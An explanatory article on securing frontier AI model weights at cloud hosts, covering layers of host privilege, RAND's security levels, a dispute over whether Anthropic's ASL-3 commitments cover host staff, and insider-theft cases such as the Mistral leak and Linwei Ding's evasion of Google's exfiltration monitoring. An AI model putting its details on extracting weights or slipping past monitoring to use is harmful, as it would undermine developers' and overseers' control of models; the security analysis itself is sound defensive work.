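# Protecting frontier model weights when hosting partners hold privileged access

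## Why a company that hosts a model can reach its weights

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns during training. The weights of the largest language models fill terabytes of storage, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model without the developer, the company that trained it. Developers seldom own all the computers they need. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, run their models largely in data centres owned by other companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A machine can run a model only if the weights are in its memory, so these hosts have working copies of weights they do not own on their equipment. Developers try to limit what a host, its staff or intruders can do with those copies, partly through hardware and partly through contracts.

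### What a thief gains

RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights deserve more protection than the rest of an AI system because they combine the results of everything expensive about training: the data, the algorithmic improvements and the computing time. The computing time reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids all of that expense and needs only the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network into which the weights fit, and computing power to run the model. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many engineers at a developer have to know the architecture, it is short enough to memorise, and RAND thought a thief might work it out from the structure of the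 weights anyway.

By contrast, someone who misuses a model through the service that runs it may face monitoring and guardrails. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, is available on Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that offers models from many developers. AWS ordinarily keeps every prompt to Fable 5 and every answer for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. For OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps the traffic that an automatic classifier has flagged, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the guardrails, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to AWS security chief Amy Herzog in *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*.

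All of these safeguards are programs and people around the weights, and a thief has no reason to recreate them. Developers also build safeguards into the weights by training models to refuse dangerous requests. Those remain after a theft, but further training can remove them. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) rated the loss of safeguards as much worse than the loss of the intellectual property.

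A developer can also withdraw a hosted model, but not a stolen copy. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 appeared on Bedrock, Anthropic asked AWS to cut off all users from it and from a sister model, Claude Mythos 5, citing a US export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Fable 5 later returned with stronger guardrails. By 2024, RAND already knew of one leading model, perhaps two, that had leaked and could not be recalled, and cited press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

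A copy of the weights also lets its holder examine the model's internals and retrain it for any purpose. A user of the service sees only the model's answers. He can train a second model to imitate them, a risk RAND included in its study, but he has to pay for that training and gets only an imitation.

### From storage into memory

Weights pass through three states between the developer and the running model, and encryption ordinarily covers the first two, storage and transit across a network. On Bedrock, AWS encrypts stored data with keys from its own key management service and data in transit with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, according to *Deep-dive within Amazon Bedrock security architecture* (2024), a summary of a talk at an AWS security conference.

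The third condition is use. A processor generates each token by doing arithmetic with the actual weights, and encrypted weights would produce garbled results. The serving software therefore decrypts the weights and loads them into the processors' memory, where they normally stay for as long as the model is taking requests, which for a popular model is around the clock.

Who owns the encryption key makes little difference once a host has to run the model. Bedrock's customers can adapt some models with their own data and encrypt the result under a key they control. As AWS's *Encryption of custom models* explains, they must then give Bedrock standing permission to use the key, including for decryption, because Bedrock could not run the model otherwise. These rules don't cover the base models that Anthropic or OpenAI deliver, but any service that runs those models must also be able to decrypt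 them.

A more privileged program can usually read what another program on the same machine has decrypted. Cohere, a Canadian developer, writes in its *Security Model* that without confidential computing, the company that supplies the machines "can read anything in host memory". Confidential computing is hardware that keeps memory encrypted or isolated during use, even from the machine's operator. Cohere sells a product built on it, so it has an interest in the warning, and its page is about customers' prompts, not weights. But this is how computers ordinarily work, and it applies to anything in memory, including weights.

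### The layers of privilege

Different people at a host have different levels of access. The lowest level is the building and the hardware, where a technician with a badge can open a machine, replace a part or attach an instrument. Cohere lists attacks that need deep physical access among the risks its design does not fully remove.

Firmware, the layer above the hardware, is the low-level code in chips and circuit boards that starts before any operating system does. Anyone who can change it can influence everything that loads afterwards. Outsiders often cannot check it. Cohere, for example, concedes that some of the firmware under its product is closed source, and that customers therefore have to trust the hardware vendor and the cloud platform to secure it.

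The next layer is the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. It allocates memory to each virtual machine and can read that memory unless special hardware prevents it. Some hosts rent out whole machines without a hypervisor, in which case the layers below matter more.

The management systems across the host's whole fleet assign programs to machines, install updates, store passwords and keys, and give the host's engineers tools for repairs. An engineer with enough authority over these systems may not need access to a hypervisor, since he can use them to start a program of his choice where the weights are or change who may read the files.

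The top layer is the model-serving service, which loads the weights and passes requests to them. A developer that rents bare computing capacity can run this layer itself and leave the lower layers to the host. On Bedrock, AWS runs every layer.

### Who owns the accounts on Bedrock

In a cloud, whoever administers an account decides who may read its files and start its machines. Bedrock's public documentation indicates that AWS's own accounts hold the models. AWS uses a separate "model deployment account" for each developer, and the developers cannot access these accounts, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. The 2024 summary of the AWS talk adds that the Bedrock service team owns and operates the account where the deployments run, and that the base model is stored in another dedicated AWS account.

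An answer on AWS's public question forum, *is there any documentation on how aws bedrock can be hipaa eligible*, quotes older AWS documentation that used a more neutral term. It said that each developer uploads its models to an "escrow account". Bedrock's own account could call the models there, but the escrow account had no permissions in Bedrock's account. "Escrow" suggests that a third party holds something between two others, but here the holder was AWS, which also ran the service.

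Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms that Claude on Bedrock runs on infrastructure that AWS manages and Anthropic's staff cannot access. The arrangement is meant to let customers send confidential text to Claude without Anthropic seeing it. But it also means Anthropic cannot log in to the machines that run its model to look for signs that the weights have been copied. It depends on AWS for any information about those machines.

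Anthropic describes this as "zero operator access", meaning that Anthropic has no access. AWS uses the same phrase about its own staff. In *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, a post on the newer software that serves models on Bedrock, AWS promises that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data, meaning prompts and answers. Its claim about weights is less sweeping. AWS writes that the services that handle them are backed by attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which code a machine is running. Herzog also credits Mantle with "industry-leading" protection for model weights, but she doesn't describe that protection in her post.

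The host also holds more than one copy of the weights. Anthropic lists seven AWS regions, in Japan, Australia, Sweden, Ireland and the United States, where a customer can have Claude answer without the request leaving the region. The weights of at least some Claude models must therefore be in all five countries. The size of frontier models protects them less against a host than against an outside thief. RAND assumed that size makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent, which is fair when a thief has to get terabytes out through a network, but a host already has the files and routinely moves them between its own sites.

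### Who hosts whom in late 2026

Anthropic has spread its work over more hosts than most AI developers have. Its *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists the agreements below, which cover both training and running models. Part of the capacity has not been built yet.

| Host | What Anthropic announced | The host's own models |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 of them new by the end of 2026 | Nova, Titan |
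| Google, with the chip company Broadcom | 5 gigawatts, starting in 2027 | Gemini |
| Microsoft, with the chip company NVIDIA | $30 billion of capacity on Microsoft's cloud, Azure | MAI |
| SpaceX | All of the Colossus 1 data centre: over 300 megawatts, over 220,000 NVIDIA processors | Grok |
| Fluidstack | $50 billion of infrastructure in the United States | None |

Four of the five sell or build models that compete with Claude, and Amazon and Google are also investors in Anthropic. The Amazon agreement will bring more capacity for running models in Europe and Asia, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). OpenAI, whose main host for years was Microsoft, now also has closed models on Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock FAQs* lists them with models from Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and Amazon. AWS promises there that neither it nor the developers will train models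 on customers' prompts or the responses, but the promise does not mention the developers' weights.

The SpaceX agreement surprised people. Both companies have confirmed it, and SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (6 May 2026) gives the same data centre and number of processors as Anthropic's announcement. SpaceX had already acquired xAI, the maker of Grok. Earlier in the year SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", and after the announcement he wrote that nobody he met there had "set off my evil detector", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic and SpaceXAI both intend the capacity for Claude's paying subscribers, and if it serves them directly, Claude's weights have to be on a rival's machines. Neither announcement covers who administers those machines or what protects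 the weights on them.

### Five threats on the host's side

The people and organisations that could exploit a host's position differ in what they can reach and in what might stop them.

A *rogue employee or contractor* works for the host and misuses access that the job requires. Such a person can usually reach only one or two of the layers. The technician can open the machine but has no password for the management systems, and the engineer with the password may never have been in the building. Separating duties, requiring a second person's approval and keeping logs all help protect against such a person.

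An *outsider who has broken into the host* has only the access he captures. If he steals an administrator's credentials, the host's systems will treat him as that administrator, so controls on staff also limit him. Controls that rely on fear of dismissal or prosecution do not restrain him, especially if he works for a foreign state.

*Another tenant* is a customer of the same host who runs work on shared equipment and has no privileged access to other customers' work. To reach a developer's weights, this tenant has to get through tenant isolation, the barriers that hosts put up between customers, for example by exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor or in a management system that serves all of them.

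*The host acting as a company* is a different threat because management itself could order staff to copy a rival's weights or study its design, or could use the weights in ways the developer never agreed to. Management controls every layer at once, and the staff who approve requests and keep the logs report to it. Cloud companies depend on the trust of customers who store far more than models with them, and one proven theft would endanger a business much larger than any model. That risk is a strong deterrent where discovery is likely, but a developer that cannot see into the host's accounts has reason to ask how likely discovery is.

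*A host compelled by a government* may have no wish to harm the developer. A state with legal power over the company or the data centre's site could order the host to hand over files or let officials in, and could forbid it to tell the developer. With copies in five countries, several states have that power. The closest public example is the directive of June 2026, which is only loosely comparable because it was addressed to Anthropic rather than AWS and led to a shutdown rather than a demand for a copy. It does show that a government order can change what happens to a hosted model within days.

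### The RAND scale

RAND's report also introduced the security levels SL1 to SL5, which developers and their critics now use to measure this kind of protection. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a developer's defences can probably withstand.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, and insiders |
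| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly states' intelligence services |
| SL5 | Operations that the most capable of those institutions treat as a top priority |

To build the scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and 6 government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, describing the classes as thresholds along a continuum. It then collected ways of stealing weights, mostly ones with evidence of use in real attacks on other systems, and asked the experts to estimate how feasible each would be for each class. The scores are rough averages of those opinions, so a level is an informed judgement about a developer's defences rather than a measurement. RAND reported that the experts sometimes disagreed significantly.

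SL3 is the lowest security level that covers insiders. A developer that claims it is claiming protection against people who already have some legitimate access, as well as against organised criminals. Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on SL5, describes SL3 the same way. People disagree about whether these insiders include the host's technicians and engineers or only the developer's own staff.

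The report allows both readings because RAND covered only measures that AI organisations can take to improve their own security. One measure it favours at SL3 is a copy-resistant interface, which lets people use the weights without being able to read them out in full. That is enough for most work on a model, but the interface is software, and on rented machines it runs on top of layers that the host controls. The scale places attackers by skill and resources, which works for the remaining threats from an intruder or a hostile tenant. It works less well for a host that decides as a company to copy the weights, or that obeys a court order to do so, because the host already has the access that the others must gain and does not need to be a skilled attacker.

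## Claude on Amazon, Google and Microsoft servers: who counts as an insider

RAND left open whether a host's staff are among the insiders that SL3 should stop. Anthropic's security policy leaves the same question open, which led to a dispute because the policy is a public promise. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that the company was breaking that promise by running Claude in the data centres of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Two people from Anthropic replied to him.

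### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

The RSP in Habryka's title is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons requires a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3. The security half of ASL-3, which also applies to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If Anthropic can neither meet this standard nor find an equivalent stopgap, it has to delete the weights.

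Version 2.2 of the policy, in force from 14 May 2025, sorts the attackers like this:

| Attacker | Does ASL-3 security cover it? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorists | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
| States using broad, untargeted techniques | Yes |
| Internal employees who pose a "basic" insider risk | Yes |
| "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders whom a state has compromised | No |
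| States that target Anthropic specifically | No |
| About ten other groups with state-level resources that can build novel attacks on unknown flaws | No |

In a footnote to the words "internal employees", Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of insider by their access to systems that process model weights. A basic insider has no access, permanent or temporary, while a sophisticated insider has permanent access or can request it for a limited time. ASL-3 should therefore stop a sales employee from stealing the weights, but Anthropic doesn't promise that it would stop an engineer who maintains the machines that run Claude.

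Most of that exclusion was new. The previous version had explicitly left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In the policy's change log, Anthropic explained that a model becomes dangerous as a weapons adviser when large numbers of people can use it without safeguards, which is more likely to result from a jailbreak (prompting that defeats a model's safeguards) than from theft. The few employees who could steal a model add little to that risk. With automated research, Anthropic's concern is that a model sabotages work inside the company, which requires no theft.

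Later that month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution, before it had decided whether the model needed it. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of the more than 100 security controls the company had added and the routes of attack it had considered. The paper lists attacks on cloud providers under supply chains. The physical attacks it describes are break-ins at offices and coercion of employees.

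The policy also requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the standard in a partner's environment. According to Anthropic, partners must have equivalent controls, including audit logs, approval for access, separation of the model from other work, and protection against their own insiders. These controls can stop a rogue technician or an intruder at the host, but they offer much less protection against the host's management.

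### Habryka's case against the promise

Habryka published his argument on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would also host Claude, having sent Anthropic a version a month or two earlier. He starts from the premise that a developer's weights are no more secure than the company that hosts them, and makes the rest of the argument in four steps.

Habryka argues from the policy's wording that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams, with no exemption for a team that belongs to a host. He considers two possible exemptions and rejects both. The first is for "insiders", which he takes to mean people who work at Anthropic, so Amazon's staff don't qualify. The second is for the ten or so groups with state-level resources. He doesn't think the hosts belong in that group, because a host would need no novel attack to reach machines it owns, and if Amazon and Google have enough skill to be included,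 so do far more than ten organisations.

Habryka inferred that Claude's weights are in many ordinary data centres from the long list of cloud regions that offered Claude. Anthropic's later documents support him as far as the hosts are concerned. Its February 2026 *Risk Report* lists Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both of which require ASL-3, as available on Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex and Microsoft's Azure. Anthropic also runs a version of Claude for national security work at more heavily guarded sites, in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where every user needs a clearance, but the commercial models are not confined to such sites.

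Habryka argued that a senior executive at a host could give an espionage team practically unlimited physical access to the machines. He thought it unlikely that Anthropic had cameras in the data centres or a tamper-proof record of who had touched the hardware. Even with both, Anthropic would have to trust the host's account of which machines they covered.

The last step, that a competent team with this kind of access could extract the weights without much difficulty, has the least public evidence. Habryka cites a paper Anthropic co-wrote on confidential inference, which means running a model so that the host cannot read it, and observes that most of the measures it recommends are not yet standard in data centres. That is good evidence about data centres in general, but it doesn't establish what Amazon, Google or Microsoft do on the machines that run Claude. None of the companies has described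 this in enough detail for an outsider to judge.

If all four steps hold, Anthropic was probably in breach. Habryka was bothered that a published commitment might have little to do with what the company did. He wanted people to know that so they would push for governance that does not depend on companies keeping their own promises. He did not call the arrangement reckless, and he had long thought the company's security commitments were unrealistically ambitious.

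He also put numbers on his views, all of them guesses for which he offered no data:

| Habryka's guess | Probability |
|---|---|
| At least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft has an espionage team capable of such a theft | About 50% |
| Any of the three would think an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year | About 6% |
| A neutral third party would prefer his reading of the policy to Anthropic's | 75% |

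He compared the scandal that would follow a theft to the one over Volkswagen's faked emissions tests, a very large scandal that a major company nevertheless brought on itself. In a postscript, he wrote that Microsoft's data centres have a worse reputation for security than Amazon's or Google's. He suspected that attackers far less capable than a state might therefore now be able to reach Claude's weights from outside, though he was "really not confident" of this.

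### Anthropic's replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under Habryka's post that the company extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys models, including clouds. He wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions for the hosts Habryka named, and that if it had, he would agree it had broken the policy. He said he could not discuss specific partners.

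Habryka asked whether this meant that no host could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's backing. By his account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update, which had excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. The two answers are compatible, because Anthropic can hold its hosts to the same controls as itself without promising anything about the people those controls let through. But the second answer is a much narrower assurance than a reader might take from the first.

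Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, gave a fuller defence, saying that the threat Habryka described had been out of scope since the May update. He thought a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, supported counting people outside the company as insiders. He also thought the category was natural, because people with authorised access are hard to defend against for much the same reasons whoever employs them, and a company has its own motives for vetting them and keeping their number small.

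Karnofsky also did not think the hosts had teams assigned to steal from partners with executives' approval, and he did not expect executives to approve such theft until AI was far more capable. A proven theft would damage a host's cloud business, which supports his view, and Habryka's own 6% estimate is not high.

Karnofsky's remaining argument was that copying by a host would not appreciably add to the risk at this level of capability, though he allowed that it might with more capable models. He was worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he argued that security that keeps out most opportunistic attackers is enough to deal with them. The reasoning is sound within its limits, since a theft by Google would give Claude to a company that already has Gemini, which is much less dangerous than giving it to a terrorist.

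These last two arguments would hold even if Habryka had read the whole policy correctly. They are reasons to think the promise should have excluded hosts, but whether it did depends on what its words mean.

### Two meanings of "insider" and two of "access"

Habryka and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100 people to count as sophisticated insiders, but he estimated that Karnofsky's definition would include 2,000 to 3,000. Karnofsky disagreed. He did not believe that thousands of people at the hosts had authorised access to model weights, so he thought the category would include more people at Anthropic than outside it.

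They were counting different kinds of access. The policy defines a sophisticated insider by access to *systems that process* weights. A data centre technician has that access because he can walk up to the servers, even if he isn't authorised to access the weights on them. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy used the other wording.

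Both questions affect whether ASL-3 covers a host's executive or technician who can get to the machines but has no authorisation for the weights:

| Whom "insider" includes | What "access" means | Status of that person |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's people only | Either meaning | An outsider, whom ASL-3 covers if he works for an espionage team |
| The host's people too | Reaching the machines | A sophisticated insider, whom ASL-3 excludes |
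| The host's people too | Authorisation for the weights | A basic insider, whom ASL-3 covers |

Habryka's threat is out of scope only under the combination in the middle row, and Karnofsky had just said that he understood access in the other sense. In the same comment he added that authorisation is separate from the ability to steal, since a company can let someone work with sensitive data and still make it very hard to steal. He guessed that people who can log in to the same machines without authorisation for the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he was not personally confident of that.

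Habryka replied that his original charge therefore stood, because he still thought many senior people at a host could extract the weights without much trouble. This repeats the fourth step of his argument, and neither side published evidence on it. Anthropic could avoid the charge by saying that the hosts' top executives are authorised, but he thought this would be absurd, because Satya Nadella of Microsoft could then download Claude to his own computer and study its architecture without Anthropic counting it as a security incident.

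The policy's wording favours Habryka on the meaning of "insider". Anthropic attached its definitions to the words "internal employees", and it justified the May exclusion by the small number of *employees* who could steal a model. The policy's baseline standard, ASL-2, lists vendors and suppliers under a different heading from the workforce. But the definitions themselves depend on what a person can access and do not mention who employs them. RAND's usage doesn't settle the question. A commenter who searched its report found that it gives company employees as an example of insiders, which leaves room for others, but almost never mentions anyone else.

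Habryka, one party to the argument, had informally polled roughly 5 to 15 people, as well as Claude and Google's Gemini, and reported that nobody outside Anthropic found Karnofsky's reading natural. Karnofsky remained unconvinced that his reading was the unusual one, but he was not confident about this.

Under the policy, where the text is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of carrying out the policy, and aims to clarify the point in the next update. In practice, then, Anthropic decides whether it has complied. Habryka preferred an explicit exemption for the major hosts, but also suggested replacing the word "insider" or at least defining it. Karnofsky said he would press for a clarification or revision.

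### The standard in 2026

By February 2026 Anthropic had moved to version 3 of the policy. In its first risk report under that version, Anthropic explains that it had come to see the lists of required controls in earlier versions as too rigid. It now describes ASL-3 by what its safeguards "aim to be", which is much harder to violate than its 2025 commitment. The safeguards still aim at high protection against most attempts to steal weights, including attempts by corporate espionage teams.

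Sophisticated insiders are still out of scope, and Anthropic still defines them as insiders with access to systems that process weights, the wording that Karnofsky could not explain. It still does not define "insider" in a way that settles whether a host's staff count.

Anthropic's reason for the exclusion had changed, however. In May 2025 it argued that stopping such people would hardly reduce the risk. In February 2026 it wrote that defending against them and against the most capable states "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". The later statement is more useful for the question of hosts because it concerns what Anthropic can do rather than what it thought worth doing.

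*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the security content of Anthropic's second risk report, finds the same exclusions there. Anthropic also admits that no frontier developer, itself included, meets the higher bar. The company expects protection to become harder, partly because new computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity, which gives attackers more places to try. Anthropic also keeps closing the easier ways of getting at a model's abilities, such as imitating its answers, which makes stealing the weights relatively more attractive.

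The remark about providers almost amounts to conceding Habryka's starting point. If some hosts are less secure than others and all of them hold the same weights, the weights are only as secure as the least secure host. Anthropic had added SpaceX to its hosts only three months earlier. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, still took the August report as moderately good news. In *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the company with disclosing problems it could have kept to itself, on the assumption that it has not left out the worst of them.

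Karnofsky's argument about consequences holds up less well now, because he tied it to the models of 2025. Tests before the release of Claude Mythos 5 found a considerable jump in its ability to attack computer systems, and Anthropic restricts the model to invited organisations. Yet Claude Fable 5, which anyone can use through Bedrock, has identical weights, according to the blog's account of the August report. Fable 5 has a broader set of classifiers that block dangerous requests, but these are not part of the weights, so anyone who copied Fable 5 from a host would have Mythos 5. How much that would matter depends on what else is available, and the blog's author considers freely circulating models such as GLM 5.3 equally capable.

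Anthropic also has a model that appears to be stronger than Mythos and does not plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model may still be on other companies' machines, since Anthropic rents capacity for training as well as for serving customers.

### Ten controls and whom they bind

In February Anthropic listed ten notable controls on its weights:

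| Control | What it does |
|---|---|
| Egress bandwidth limits | Cap the rate at which data can leave sensitive environments |
| Two-party approval | Requires a second employee to approve access to weights |
| Binary allowlisting | Lets only pre-approved software run on employees' devices |
| Hardware security keys | Make stolen passwords and fake login pages much less useful |
| Device authorisation | Lets only approved devices that Anthropic manages log in to systems with weights |
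| Cloud storage restrictions | Prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside Anthropic's perimeter |
| Short privileged sessions | Force powerful cloud accounts to log in again every hour |
| Network segmentation | Keeps an intruder in a less sensitive system from moving to a more sensitive one |
| Central monitoring | Collects logs and flags unusual activity automatically |
| Network source policies | Reject sensitive operations that come from unapproved locations, even with valid credentials |

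The August report lists the same ten controls. In the public version, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six, so outsiders cannot tell which controls have known weaknesses.

Under two-party approval, an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical key and writes a justification, and a second person has to authorise the request at that moment. The permission expires automatically, as Anthropic explained in 2025. A thief who has taken over one employee's account still needs another person to agree.

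Limits on egress, the traffic that leaves a protected network, exploit the size of the weights. Anthropic called them its more unusual and experimental control. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a 1-terabyte file leaves in about 13 minutes, and a thief could finish before anyone had read the first alert. At 10 megabits a second, the same file takes a little over 9 days. The weights run to several terabytes, so the real times would be several times longer. A low limit is practicable because the answers a model sends to its users are mostly text and need little bandwidth by comparison. The limit only has to slow a theft enough for monitoring systems to detect the unusual flow and block it.

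In May 2025 Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped to reach a rate that would make it very difficult to copy the weights undetected. It went further during a company-wide security drive that began in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights. About 150 product engineers joined the drive from other work. Under the policy's definition, reducing the number of people with standing access should also reduce the number of sophisticated insiders, at least among Anthropic's staff.

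An egress limit binds a host less than it binds an outside thief, because the host runs the network that the data would cross.

Most of the other controls have a similar limit. Approved laptops, security keys and second signatures govern how Anthropic's employees reach the weights, but a host's technician does not go through them. The restrictions on storage, sessions and network locations depend on the cloud's own access system, which the host operates. All these controls are sensible defences against criminals and against theft by Anthropic's staff, and they would catch an intruder who had stolen an Anthropic employee's credentials. For protection against the host's people, Anthropic relies on the equivalent controls it requires the host to have.

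### The ratings of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews that rated Anthropic and OpenAI on RAND's scale. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both below it. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3, far below what they would need against a state such as China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thought their spending on security did not match their own warnings about risk and the government should require more of them.

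Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection has some merit because an outside reviewer cannot test two-party approval or measure an egress limit, and so might give too low a rating. But a reviewer without access can also miss weaknesses and give too high a rating.

The disagreement is only about whether Anthropic fully reaches SL3. Anthropic does not claim SL4, and *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an analysis from earlier in 2026, had already put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Anthropic's own exclusions give a reason to doubt that it fully reaches that level. SL3 is supposed to reduce the threat from insiders, but Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes every insider with access to the systems that process the weights, and these are the people best placed to steal them,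 whether they work for Anthropic or for a host.

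## Insiders who took or leaked what they could reach

Court records, company statements and news reports give detailed accounts of several insider thefts at technology companies, though few involve model weights. In three of the five incidents below, the people responsible worked for a customer or supplier of the company they harmed. A host's technicians are in a similar position, since they work near the developer's weights but for another company.

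| Company harmed | Who employed the insiders | What their work let them reach | What they took or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 2024 | An early customer | A copy of a model's weights | The weights |
| Google, 2022–23 | Google | Confidential designs for AI data centres | More than 1,000 files |
| Ubiquiti, 2020 | Ubiquiti | The company's cloud accounts, as an administrator | Gigabytes of confidential data |
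| Coinbase, 2024–25 | Outsourcing firms, at least in part | Customer records | Personal data of 69,461 people |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Data-labelling firms | A platform for collecting training data | Claude Mythos Preview, through a stolen key |

### Mistral's customer

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unknown language model on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An anonymous user linked to them the same day on the message board 4chan. Users noticed that the model took prompts in Mistral's format, and on one benchmark it came close to OpenAI's GPT-4, then the strongest model available. Within days, VentureBeat reported, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer.

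Mistral had trained this model in a hurry, starting from Meta's Llama 2, so that it could begin work with a few selected customers. It gave them the weights and then depended on each customer to protect its copy. The leaked copy had a watermark, a hidden mark that lets an owner recognise its files. A watermark may help to trace a leak but can't prevent one. The copy was also quantised, meaning its numbers had been rounded so it could run on weaker computers, and other users soon produced an unquantised version.

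Mensch left a comment under the post suggesting that the poster "might consider attribution", and the company seemed to have no plans to remove the model, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. He did not ask Hugging Face to take the files down, and he did not name the customer or the employee.

The Mistral leak is the closest public parallel to a hosting partner losing a developer's weights. An employee of another company, which held a working copy with Mistral's consent, leaked it. The parallel is limited because Mensch described the model as old and said Mistral had distributed it "quite openly", whereas Anthropic and OpenAI guard their current models far more closely. A large cloud company also has more security staff than a typical early customer of a start-up, and more to lose. But the employee needed no technical skill beyond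 copying files, and the leak became known because somebody published the model. If the employee had kept the files or passed them quietly to a competitor, Mistral might never have found out.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding helped build the software that runs Google's AI data centres, which Google rents to other companies, including Anthropic. Google hired him in 2019 to make graphics processors work efficiently for its own projects and for cloud clients. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024), the job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, the software that manages it and the AI models that run on it.

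Prosecutors alleged that Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and continued until May 2023. They first counted more than 500 files, then more than 1,000 in a US Department of Justice announcement of new charges. The files described Google's own AI chips, its graphics processor systems, a custom network card and the software that coordinates thousands of chips. The charges do not concern model weights or a cloud customer's property.

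Google had guards, cameras and badge readers, approved each device before letting it onto the network, and logged employees' file transfers. Software also compared where employees had badged in with where they were logging on. Google restricted its most sensitive designs to staff whose jobs required them, but Ding was among those staff. The monitoring of outgoing data should have caught him, but he changed the form of the documents before uploading them, which according to prosecutors helped him evade immediate detection.

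Google first noticed an upload on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files to a second account. Six days later he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the earlier uploads. He resigned on 26 December. Google did not lock his laptop or search his network history until after it learned, on 29 December, that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the chief executive of a Chinese start-up. The search revealed the earlier uploads, the oldest of them 19 months old. Camera footage showed that a colleague had been scanning his badge at the office while he was in China.

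Google's logs had contained the evidence all along, but nobody had a reason to look for it. The signed statement also achieved little. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding copied the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, which was after he had sworn he no longer had any.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, which require an intent to benefit a foreign government, but let the trade-secret convictions stand. He saw no sign that Ding meant to give secrets to anyone in the Chinese government, only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money" from them, as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted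 of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

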